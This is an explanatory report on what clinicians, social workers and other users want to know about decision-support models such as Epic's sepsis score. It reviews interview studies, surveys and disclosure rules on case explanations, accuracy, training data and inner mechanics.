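# What users need to know about a decision-support model before they rely on it

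## Decision-support models and what their users can be told

A decision-support model is a machine-learning model that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Banks use these models to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay, social services use them to sort reports of possible child neglect, and hospitals use them to pick out patients who may be getting worse. The developers choose a type of rule for turning inputs into an output and a collection of past cases, and a computer adjusts the rule until it fits those cases. Because the developers do not write the final rule themselves, they often cannot tell a doctor why the model produced a particular number.

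Some hospitals use a decision-support model to identify patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, supplies a sepsis model that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, recalculates it every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when it is above a threshold. A nurse may respond by calling a doctor and drawing blood for tests, or may check the patient, decide that they look well, and take no further action. According to Epic's own count, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model in August 2025.

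Most of the score's alerts are false. Wong and colleagues studied it across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients above the threshold had sepsis, depending on the system. At the University of Michigan, which had the lowest percentage, about 41 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, and the score flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 163 people without sepsis, or 17% of the other 959. A nurse checking all 188 flagged patients would find sepsis in one out of every seven or eight. The other 16 patients with sepsis did not cross the threshold in time.

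The model is still far better than guessing. In randomly chosen pairs of Michigan patients, one with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis had the higher score 82% of the time. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the figure was 92%. Statisticians call this measure the area under the curve, or AUC, and it is a common way to report a model's accuracy. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) object that AUC doesn't account for how rare the condition is, and so gives a clinician who receives an alert nothing to act on. The MetroHealth results support their objection, since four out of five flagged patients there did not have sepsis despite the AUC of 0.92.

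Accuracy also varies from place to place. For the first version of Epic's model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The meaning of a score can vary too. To catch 60% of cases with the second version, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. True and false alerts look the same on the nurse's screen.

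### Trust, reliance and mental models

Trust is the user's belief that the model's advice is good enough to depend on, and reliance is acting on that advice. Users often have one without the other. A nurse may tell an interviewer that she doesn't trust the score but still call a doctor at every alert because hospital policy requires it. Her colleague may speak well of the score but stop checking its alerts after the third false alarm of the shift.

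Overreliance means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong. A sepsis score that is wrongly high can lead to a needless blood test, but one that is wrongly low is more dangerous, because a nurse may stop watching a feverish patient. The opposite mistake is to reject advice that was right. Anything that simply makes people follow the model more often will reduce this second mistake but increase overreliance, so greater trust is a poor goal on its own. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) distinguishes appropriate trust from greater trust for this reason, and notes that product teams tend to worry about users who trust the system too little.

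A mental model is the user's idea of how the system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Users form one even if nobody explains the system to them. A nurse who has decided that the score depends mostly on fever will not expect an alert for a confused, elderly patient with a low temperature, and may not believe the alert when it comes. One way to find out what a user's mental model contains is to ask them to predict the system's output for new cases and then interview them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes this combination as promising. The prediction task has the advantage of not relying on users to judge their own understanding.

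### The kinds of information

In 2009 Brian Lim and Anind Dey classified the information users want about a system by the question it answers. They were studying context-aware applications, which react to circumstances such as the user's location, and collected questions from members of the public who read scenarios about such applications. Liao and colleagues describe the classification as covering inputs, outputs, questions about how the system works (how, why, why not, what if, what else), certainty and control.

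Liao and her two co-authors adapted the list to machine learning while designing a study of product designers at IBM. They kept how, why, why not and what if, and added questions about training data and performance. They also added two questions about changes to a case: what is the smallest change that would have produced a different prediction, and how much could the case change and still get the same one?

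Users also need to know a model's purpose and known limits, as a near miss described by Sendak and colleagues shows. A team had built a model to predict death in hospital so that clinicians could start conversations about palliative care early. During planning, someone asked whether it could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care. Nobody could immediately say what harm that might do. Soon afterwards, an interdisciplinary team designed a one-page "Model Facts" label, laid out like the product information on a drug packet, with sections on how the model calculates the score, how well it has performed, directions for use, and warnings.

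The table puts these together for a sepsis score.

| Kind of information | The nurse's question | What a hospital could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which readings go into the score? | The score uses age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. |
| Overall procedure | How do the readings become a number? | The software adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and rescales the total to between 0 and 100. |
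| Why this output | Why does this patient have a 41? | A high lactate level and a fast heart rate raised the score most. |
| Why not another | Why is she above the threshold when the man in the next bed is below it? | Their readings are alike except for lactate, which is normal in his case. |
| What would change it | What would bring her below the threshold? | With a normal lactate result her score would be 11. |
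| Certainty | How firm is this particular score? | Her blood count is not back yet, so the score may still move a good deal. |
| Past accuracy | How often is an alert right? | Of every 100 patients above the threshold in this hospital, 13 had sepsis. |
| Training data | Which patients did the developers fit it to? | The developers adjusted the score to past records of adult inpatients here. |
| Purpose | What is it for? | The score is a prompt to check for sepsis early; it does not select a treatment. |
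| Known limits | When should I ignore it? | Do not use the score in intensive care without further evaluation. |

The patient and her readings are invented. The accuracy figure comes from Michigan. The training data and the warning about missing blood counts match what Wong and colleagues report about the second version of Epic's model. The last two rows are modeled on the warnings in Sendak and colleagues' label.

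Only the second row concerns the model's inner mechanics, meaning the weights, rules or computing steps that turn inputs into an output. The three rows after it are case explanations, which are accounts of why the model gave a particular output for a particular patient. Inputs, past accuracy, training data, purpose and known limits are general information, which is the same for every patient. Certainty fits neither group, because it applies to a single case but doesn't explain it. At the time of the IBM interviews, products offered general information more often than case explanations. Some description of the data or the algorithm came with 68.8% of the products, while 37.5% explained individual decisions.

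Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened rather than something else they had in mind. A nurse who asks about a patient's score of 41 may mean "why is it not 15, as it was this morning?" or "why her and not him?", and those questions have different answers. A list of every input to the score may contain both answers without making either easy to find.

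### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

Some models are short enough to read. The standard example is logistic regression, in which each input $x$ has a fixed weight $w$ and the computer adds up the products:

$$z = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The second formula converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the weights can work out a patient's risk by hand and see what each input added. If "heart rate above 90" has a weight of 0.7, a heart rate above 90 roughly doubles the predicted odds of sepsis (since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2), whatever the patient's other readings are. The model therefore needs no separate explanation. Mueller and colleagues write that decision makers can understand a model like this and defend it to the executives and regulators who have to accept it, but that they can no longer do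 so with deep neural networks.

Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, a type of model that users can read if they have the formula. But the model was proprietary, and a company can keep even a simple formula secret. The second version uses gradient-boosted trees. The computer builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. A person can follow any single tree but can hardly follow the combined result. A neural network is even harder to follow because it passes the inputs through many layers of weighted sums, and a single weight in the middle layers has no meaning that a nurse could use.

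The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Epic had changed more than the model's readability, so the comparison can't show whether the first version was less accurate because it was easier to read. The new model was fitted to each site's own patients, and Wong and colleagues suspect that the old one suffered from its use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order may only reflect the doctor's own suspicion. A plain list of the model's inputs is enough to alert users to this problem.

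When nobody can read a model directly, developers use a second method to explain its output afterwards. The most familiar kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it moved the output. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on all of them, fits a short linear formula to the results and reports that formula's weights. Another, SHAP, calculates how much the output changes when an input is added to each possible combination of the others, and takes a weighted average of these changes. *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a web calculator for use with patients who have bleeding in the brain. Staff enter eight values and get a risk estimate with a coloured bar showing the attributions, where red marks the inputs that raised the predicted risk of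 sepsis and blue marks those that lowered it.

An attribution answers the question "why". In Liao and colleagues' mapping of methods to questions, it does not answer "why not" or "what would change it", which require methods that search for a similar case with a different outcome. The choice of method therefore determines which of the nurse's questions can be answered.

An explanation produced after a model gives its output is a separate calculation about the model, and it can be wrong. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (2019) raised this problem for neural networks, noting that an explanation may not cover all of the model's internal process (completeness) and may not describe it accurately (soundness). The same problems may affect a reasoning trace, the text that a language model writes before its final answer.

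Even an accurate explanation of a model's output can omit facts its users need. Sendak and colleagues retell the case of a model that Microsoft researchers described in 2015, which predicted death among patients with pneumonia and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. An attribution would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the model's risk score. But the patients with asthma had survived because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A doctor using the score to decide whom to send home would have needed to know this about the training data, and details about the model's weights would not have revealed it.

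### What developers have to disclose

US regulators have mostly asked for general information. Since January 2025, certified health record software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". A blog post, Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), lists what these cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, its validation and its upkeep. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reported in October that a final federal rule will eliminate the requirement for these "model cards". Most provisions of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), take effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and a few on 1 January 2027.

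Developers still have a weaker incentive to explain their models. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, does not regulate some software as a device if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they need not rely primarily on it (*Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026). According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These recommendations are not binding and, like the 31 attributes, do not include disclosing the weights.

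Vendors and hospitals largely choose what to show, and they have three questions to settle. The first is whether users want to know how the model works internally or would rather know how often its alerts are right and for which patients. The second is how much information to show. A nurse with a dozen patients will not read 31 attributes at each alert, and at some point more information makes her understanding or her decisions worse, which is called information overload. The third is what simplifying leaves out. Somebody has to cut the explanation to the two lines that fit on the screen, and this may remove the line about asthma.

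## Asking users what they need before they rely on a model

Researchers have asked doctors, nurses, social workers and product designers what they want to know about decision-support models. Almost everyone wanted reasons for the model's output. Their other answers varied a good deal, partly because they do different jobs and partly because the researchers asked at different moments and in different ways.

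### What physicians demanded in 1981

Around 1980 several research groups were building consultation systems, programs that advised physicians on diagnosis and treatment. Earlier researchers had mostly surveyed doctors about their views of computers in general. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked what a consultation system would have to be able to do. Of the 146 physicians who answered, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford University. The other 61 had not registered and were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors.

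The physicians rated 15 demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They gave the highest average rating, 1.42, to the demand that a system be able to explain its decisions. The demand that it never make a wrong diagnosis came second to last, with an average of −0.45, and the demand that it become the standard for acceptable medical practice came last.

The physicians did not require a program to be perfect, just as they don't expect perfection from a human consultant. But none of the statements they rated was about whether they would accept a program that was often wrong, so the ratings don't show that they cared more about explanations than about accuracy.

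The questionnaire also did not specify what an explanation should contain. Either a page of formulas or a reference to a textbook would have met the top demand. The closest item, on whether the system should simulate a physician's thought processes, averaged 0.64, with wide disagreement. Teach and Shortliffe recommended explanations that users would find "understandable and persuasive", adapted to how much each user knows, but aiming to persuade users is risky when the advice may be wrong.

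After the course, half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of the demands stayed the same. So learning about computers made these doctors demand more of them. Teach and Shortliffe expected a national survey to give similar results, which seems optimistic because more than half of their sample had signed up for a computing course.

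### Before the first case and in the middle of one

Interviews can show what people want explained. In *Hello AI*, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer, to learn what pathologists need when first introduced to such an assistant. The pathologists wanted to know much more than the reasons for single predictions. They compared the model to a colleague they might ask for a second opinion. They know what standards a colleague applies and how these fit with their own habits, and they wanted to know the same about the model.

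Two years later the Google team set out the requests under four headings, in Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*:

- **Capabilities and limitations:** how well the model does overall, and how well it does on the kinds of tissue that people find hard.
- **Functionality:** what information the model uses, for example whether it has the patient's history.
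- **Medical point of view:** who graded the slides in the training data, and whether the model tends to grade cancers as more or less severe.
- **Design objective:** what the developers optimised the model for, such as catching every cancer or avoiding false alarms.

The third of these may surprise a software developer, who will probably think of the grades in the training data as the correct answers. A pathologist knows that a person assigned those grades, and that another expert might have graded some slides differently.

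The team couldn't answer some of the requests. Pathologists asked how the model handled crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled which slides contained any, so the team couldn't compute the model's accuracy on them. The team did have the usual figures, precision (the share of the model's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds), but these were little help because the pathologists didn't know their own error rates to compare them with. They wanted to know something closer to how likely they were to be grading a case too high when they called it grade group 2, and how likely the model was to do the same. The team later compared the model's mistakes with those of general pathologists and labelled the difficult kinds of tissue. A developer who only asks users at the end of a project may need months of labelling to answer them.

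Health professionals in a later study had similar wishes. *Improving Health Professionals* (2024), which covers their first introduction to a model, reports that they wanted benchmarks, practical benefits and a chance to try the system, in addition to the usual performance figures.

Staff who treat emergencies emphasize different needs. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The researchers had no working model to show, so they asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a patient who looked well but had a high risk score.

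In that position, people wanted to know which measurements had set off the alarm, so that they could compare them with their own judgement and decide whether to go back to the bedside or order more tests. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was, what had changed in the patient's condition, and what the model might have missed. They would accept lower accuracy if they could see why the model did badly. Several saw explanations as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues, a use that has little to do with whether the model is right.

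The pathologists wanted general information and the intensive-care doctors wanted case explanations, but this difference may reflect the situations the researchers put them in rather than their specialties. The pathologists were meeting a new assistant, while the intensive-care clinicians were responding to an imaginary alarm that contradicted them. Anyone contradicted by an alarm is likely to ask why. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed at IBM described the same pattern within a single product. Their users asked about data and outputs when they were starting out, and asked "why" when a result surprised them. An interviewer who covers only one of these moments will probably miss many of the questions that arise in the other.

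*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) used groups instead of individual interviews. Four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol took part in two sessions of about 35 minutes. The researchers spent the first 15 minutes on how the participants currently make decisions before bringing up AI.

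The Bristol staff cared about how a system words its advice. One doctor would not trust a system that kept announcing that a patient could leave intensive care, but would take more notice of one that listed the factors supporting discharge. Another doctor did not want a system to recommend actions at all, and worried that a list of three options would stop people thinking of a fourth. The staff also said that much of their judgement rests on things a computer doesn't record, such as how a patient looks from the end of the bed. They did not explicitly ask for a warning about these gaps, but a clinician would find it hard to weigh the model's advice without knowing about them.

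Both intensive-care studies are small. The Toronto study used a convenience sample of clinicians who already knew something about machine learning, and no consultants (the most senior doctors) joined the Bristol sessions. The studies are good evidence that some clinicians have these needs, but they don't reliably indicate how many do.

### Watching the work before asking about it

The most thorough of these studies is about child welfare. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county. Their job includes screening, or deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. The county was introducing a model that scores each case from 1 to 20 based on how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years.

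The researchers first spent two days watching screeners work without the model. A team spent five to ten minutes on a case, mostly listing what made abuse more likely ("risk factors") and less likely ("protective factors"). The decision itself took a minute or two. From this, the researchers learned how little time an explanation could take and which words to use in it.

Next, three teams each reviewed seven to nine past reports, this time with the score. They tended to ignore the score when it conflicted with their intuition. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. The teams found this need by trying to use the score, so they didn't have to imagine it.

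In the interviews that followed, the screeners said they wanted to know why the model gave a score, how much each factor counted, and what steps the model took. They also wanted to know what could change to reduce a child's risk. The model couldn't be used to answer that, because it had only learned which facts tend to accompany removal from home. Changing one of those facts might lower the score without making the child any safer. Developers can therefore mislead users by giving them information they want.

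Some screeners wanted to see similar past cases, and others thought this would be too much to take in during a short review. When the researchers produced a mock-up of the page, screeners raised a more serious objection, which was that they are discouraged from deciding a case by its resemblance to an old one because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling predictions. The researchers left the page out of the version they tested.

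Thirteen screeners then tried the remaining pages on example cases, completing 73 case analyses. They marked the list of factors behind the individual score as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, the page showing how past cases with the same score had turned out in 20.5%, and the page for testing "what if" changes in 16.4%. They never marked the page on each factor's importance across all cases as helpful, although it also described the model's logic and accuracy.

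This seems at odds with the same group's earlier request for the model's steps. The page may not have been what they meant, or they may have wanted the information at another time. They had already said that the mock-up held too much to use during a decision and would suit training better. Either way, their request in an interview did not predict what they rated as helpful with a case on the screen. The percentages are also the screeners' own ratings, and people may rate an explanation as helpful without using it.

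### Question lists and workshops

Some researchers collect users' questions instead of their opinions about explanations. Liao and colleagues asked each of 20 designers to list what users had asked about a product, then showed them cards with prepared types of question and a blank card for anything missing. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the prepared types covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and used the rest to add new types of question, such as how the system will change over time, what a term means, and what results other people have had.

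When the designers sorted the cards, they often ranked "why" questions first and repeatedly ranked performance last. They explained that users couldn't do much with an accuracy percentage and wanted to know whether the system was good enough for a particular purpose. The pathologists had no use for bare percentages either, though they did want to know where the model was weak. Performance's low ranking probably has more to do with how developers report accuracy than with a lack of interest in mistakes.

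Another reason for caution is that the designers all worked for one company and were speaking on behalf of their users. Some hesitated to show accuracy figures because users might be put off if the figures didn't match their own experience. That is a product team's concern, and a nurse might well want to see the figures precisely because they might not match.

In *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, Vorm collected questions from graduate students in human-computer interaction instead of starting with a list. The students read five short stories in which an imaginary system gave advice, for instance on investments or cancer treatment. They wrote down every question they would want answered before following the advice, one per sticky note. Together, they then sorted the notes on a whiteboard into seven groups: data, uncertainty, logic, reliability,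 personalisation, confidence and social information.

Students in the workshop asked questions that are largely missing from the clinical interviews, such as whether a recommendation served their own interests or a company's profit, and how many other people had accepted or rejected it. They also thought that users' needs would depend on how critical the decision was and how much the system relied on outside data. However, none of the students had to treat a patient or invest a client's money based on the answers. A workshop like this is an easy way to collect many questions, but the people who will use the model have to say which ones matter.

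### What recurs across professions

The table compares four groups. A dash means that the researchers report nothing either way, so it should not be read as a refusal.

| Kind of information | Pathologists | Intensive-care and emergency staff | Child-welfare screeners | Users of IBM products, according to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output | Yes, but far from enough | Yes, especially when they disagree with it | Yes | Yes, often the top priority |
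| Known limits | Yes, including errors no person would make | Yes | — | Yes |
| Purpose and meaning of the output | Yes, including what developers optimised for | — | Yes; one team could not interpret the score | Yes, above all how to make use of it |
| Inputs and training data | Yes, including who labelled the data | Yes, mainly the inputs | — | Yes, mostly when starting out |
| Accuracy | Yes, by type of case and compared with their own | Useful at first; later their own experience counts for more | — | Low priority as a bare figure |
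| Certainty of this output | — | Yes | — | Designers doubted that users could act on it |
| Overall procedure | — | One doctor wanted the weights but feared too much detail | Yes, in interviews | Mostly users with a technical background |
| What would change the output | — | Not in an emergency | Yes, in interviews | Rarely |
| Similar past cases | — | Perhaps for diagnosis, not in an emergency | Divided | Useful to some analysts |

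Reasons for the individual output appear in every column. Limits, purpose and inputs appear in three of the four, and the gaps may only mean that nobody asked. The remaining rows show less agreement. Similar cases and "what if" questions did badly with people who have minutes or less to decide, so the time available may matter more than the profession. The row on overall procedure is the hardest to interpret, because the screeners clearly asked for this information but nearly everyone else had doubts about it. Interviews alone can't settle the dispute over whether users need to know a model's inner mechanics.

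### How asking goes wrong

A user who is asked "would you like to know why the model gave this score?" has little reason to say no. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "why-not mentality", a term from earlier work by some of the same researchers. People accept the explanation because it seems to have no downside, but later they have to read it at work. Unneeded explanations can add to the user's mental load, and some lower trust by drawing attention to flaws.

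Open questions avoid this problem but create another one. If the interviewer asks what the user would like to have explained and offers no examples, the user has to imagine using the system, getting confused, and wanting an explanation. The needs users imagine may not be the ones they would have at work, an error Deters and colleagues call hypothetical bias.

Both problems affect the studies above. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked several "would it be helpful?" questions, including whether clinicians would like to see the measurements that had influenced the model most. Zytek and colleagues also suggested kinds of information and asked whether they might help. Vorm's students and the Toronto clinicians answered questions about hypothetical systems. Teach and Shortliffe's physicians could ask for explanations without giving anything up, though they still rated four of the 15 demands negatively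 on average.

The demand for reasons is still credible, because it appeared when people rated statements, when they imagined alarms, and among screeners who had just struggled with a real score. But the number of people who said yes to an explanation is weak evidence that they need it, because the why-not mentality pushes people towards accepting. Their refusals and disagreements are stronger evidence, so when screeners object to being shown similar cases, they probably mean it.

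Deters and colleagues tried to avoid both biases by asking about the recent past. In their online survey, 66 people named the three programs they had used most recently. For each program, they recalled up to five moments when they had needed an explanation and described what they had done and felt. The researchers used the answers to compile 17 kinds of user behaviour, eight kinds of system event, and 14 emotions or physical reactions that may indicate a need for explanation. For example, entering a wrong password several times suggests that the user needs help, although a single wrong entry needs no explanation.

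A hospital could look for similar signs in its own records, such as a nurse who keeps switching between the score and the patient's chart. It would have to test whether these signs indicate a need, because the survey covered everyday software rather than decision-support models. The method also still depends on memory. To help participants remember, the researchers gave them an example of each type of need, which may have suggested some needs to them.

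### Reducing both biases in an interview

If a sepsis score is already in use, an interviewer can begin by asking a nurse about a specific event: "Tell me about the last alert you doubted. What did you do next?" Her answer may reveal a need that she wouldn't have thought to mention. If the model is new, the interviewer can instead show users past cases with the model's real predictions, as with the screeners in Colorado. Watching a shift first helps the interviewer know what the nurse was doing when the alert arrived.

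Any list of options should come after this, and choosing some options should mean giving up others. The interviewer could lay out ten cards, one for each kind of information, and say that the alert screen has room for two. Tonekaboni and colleagues did a mild version of this when they ended by asking which of all the options would be most useful and actionable. Sorting cards by priority has the same effect, provided the users do the sorting.

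A follow-up question can test whether the information would matter. The interviewer might ask a nurse, "Suppose the score is high mainly because of the patient's lactate level. What would you do? What if it were mainly because of the patient's heart rate?" If the nurse would do the same thing in both cases, knowing which measurement raised the score probably won't change her decision. She may still want to know for another reason, such as having to justify calling a doctor at night, and the interviewer should ask about that too.

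The interviewer should go through these steps twice, once for when the nurse is introduced to the score and once for when an alert comes during a busy shift, and keep the two lists separate. Rough mock-ups are worth making at this stage, because in Colorado the objection to similar cases became clear only when screeners had a mock-up in front of them.

Another method is to let people ask for explanations as they work and count what they request. In an earlier study, Deters and others made an explanation available at every point in a program and recorded which ones participants opened. Opening one takes time, so people no longer have a reason to accept every explanation offered. The researchers consider this method impractical for large systems because someone has to write all the explanations in advance. It may be feasible for one alert screen with ten kinds of information.

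Even a good interview will miss needs that users don't know they have. A doctor who doesn't know that a pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk will not ask about asthma. The Google team had this problem with its prostate model, which might mark half of a single gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, a mistake no pathologist would make. Different engineers knew about different quirks, and the team had to collect this knowledge from them. Interviewers should therefore also ask the people who built the model what it gets wrong that a user would never expect.

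## Deciding whether users need the inner mechanics

The child-welfare screeners in Colorado asked to see the steps their model took, but most other users had doubts about this kind of information. Findings from newer studies of clinicians also seem mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers asked and in what people mean when they say they want to know how a model works.

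### What clinicians say

The strongest-looking figure in favour of explaining inner mechanics comes from a survey of 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, most of whom worked in intensive care or emergency departments. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45 of them (79%) agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust. The 95% confidence interval is 67% to 88%, so a majority of such clinicians probably hold this view. However, the interval allows only for chance, not for bias in who responded. The clinicians volunteered after an email, a flyer or a presentation, and nobody knows how many others saw the invitation and ignored it.

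The statement they agreed with is also ambiguous. The results table gives it as "Understanding AI outputs increases trust", while the text describes it as understanding how AI generates its outputs. A nurse might agree with the first version because she wants to know what a sepsis score of 41 means, or which laboratory result raised it. She could learn both without knowing how decision trees work.

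The same researchers interviewed 11 staff and showed them mock alerts suggesting a different intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a version with a fuller explanation of the recommendation and a link to the study behind it, and two wanted a short message with the link. A link to a clinical study gives a reason for the treatment but little information about the algorithm's steps. The mock alerts differed in several ways at once, so these preferences are only weak evidence.

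Doctors who read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, gave nearly the opposite answer. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians. They defined explainability as being able to understand all the steps by which an algorithm produces its output. Most of the clinicians, though the researchers give no exact count, had no particular preference for understanding how the algorithm reached its decision, as long as it was certain to be highly accurate. One emergency doctor preferred to know less in practice, because there was already too much to deal with. A few wanted explanations, for example to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients.

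The condition about accuracy is important, because the same clinicians distrusted the software they already had, and some had learned in training to ignore it. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine labelled a trace "STEMI", a kind of heart attack that needs urgent treatment, and the doctor could see no sign of one. Knowing which part of the trace had triggered the label would have helped, and the interviewees liked a display that gave this kind of case explanation by colouring the relevant part. They were fairly indifferent to the inner mechanics, in this case the explainable, rule-based method that had produced the colours.

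For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about devices that read brain signals and adjust electrical stimulation in response. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a network. Without prompting, only three raised formal explanation methods, such as rankings of important inputs. Eleven had concerns about what the device would do, and seven wanted clear safety limits, for instance on stimulation while a patient is driving. Four doubted that the training data covered the range of symptoms they see.

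Three out of 20 is low partly because of how the researchers counted. Doctors rarely know the names of explanation methods, so few will mention them, and some who don't might still find one useful. These devices are also a poor comparison for a decision-support model because they can change the stimulation without waiting for a doctor's approval, and a doctor who isn't reviewing each recommendation has less use for an explanation of each one.

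One interviewee nevertheless gave a good example of why doctors should see something of what a model has learned. In a research project, an algorithm had treated a hormone level as an important predictor. The data scientist was pleased, but the clinician called the result nonsense, recognising the hormone level as a sign that patients were taking a drug given only to the very sick. The clinician could spot the problem from just a list of the most influential inputs.

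### A review with the same studies on both sides

Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, searched three databases in March 2024 and kept 40 studies of trust in health care AI. Thirteen discussed the systems' inner workings. The reviewers cite ten of these for the view that physicians don't need an engineer's understanding and would rather know about the data, the development process and the testing. But they also cite two studies as finding that information about inner workings improved physicians' trust and their intention to use a system.

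Both studies are also among the ten. For *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (2022), Hallowell, Badger and colleagues conducted 20 interviews with geneticists, data scientists and others about software that suggests rare diseases from photographs of faces. Many interviewees thought that trust should rest on some awareness of how algorithms work, but the researchers did not measure whether such awareness raised anyone's trust. *Investigating the Impact of User Trust* is a survey about ChatGPT, and its main findings concern how far trust predicts people's use of it, which is a different question.

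Mertz and colleagues' section on explanations of individual outputs has a similar problem. They cite a paper whose title begins "Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust" among the studies in which trust increased with explainability. Their review is fair evidence that clinicians often ask about data and testing, but not good evidence that showing them the inner workings raises their trust.

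### How far the wording explains the split

Respondents to the Emory survey did not have to give anything up for an explanation. Neither did the 170 physicians in an earlier survey, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) point out that this earlier survey did not ask the physicians to accept lower accuracy in return. The electrocardiogram study asked about explanation on the assumption that accuracy was already high. Because the studies asked such different questions, a doctor could agree with the majority in all three without contradicting herself.

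*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 members of the public in the US and UK. In the first few, participants rated how important it was for an AI system to be explainable even if it performed accurately. Representative samples in the two countries gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 on a five-point scale, above the midpoint of "moderately important". Ratings were higher for decisions with more at stake.

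In two later studies, participants moved a slider between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high. So people were most willing to give up explanations in the situations where they rated them most important. The slider exaggerates the choice, since no hospital would buy a sepsis score with no accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

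Van der Veer and colleagues gave participants more realistic options and much more time. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry, spent five days hearing from expert witnesses and discussing three kinds of automated system. The first was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully. The second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave almost no explanation.

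Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, and 33 chose it for matching donor kidneys to patients. One group compared the kidney decision to a lottery, where a winner only needs to know they have won. But for deciding which offenders should go on a rehabilitation programme instead of to court, only eight chose the most accurate system, and 15 chose the one with full explanations. Jurors thought an explanation could help an offender change, and that past bias might have affected the data. For recruitment, 20 preferred the system in the middle.

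| Who answered | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 57 acute-care clinicians | Does understanding AI outputs increase trust? | 79% agreed |
| 170 physicians | Do you prefer explainable AI? (No loss of accuracy mentioned) | 88% did |
| 23 clinicians who use electrocardiograms | Do you need to understand how the algorithm reached its decision? | Most had no preference if accuracy was high |
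| 20 clinicians in neurology, neurosurgery and psychiatry | What do you want to know? (No explanation methods suggested) | 3 raised formal explanation methods |
| 36 jurors, kidney matching | Would you give up accuracy for an explanation? | 33 chose the most accurate system |
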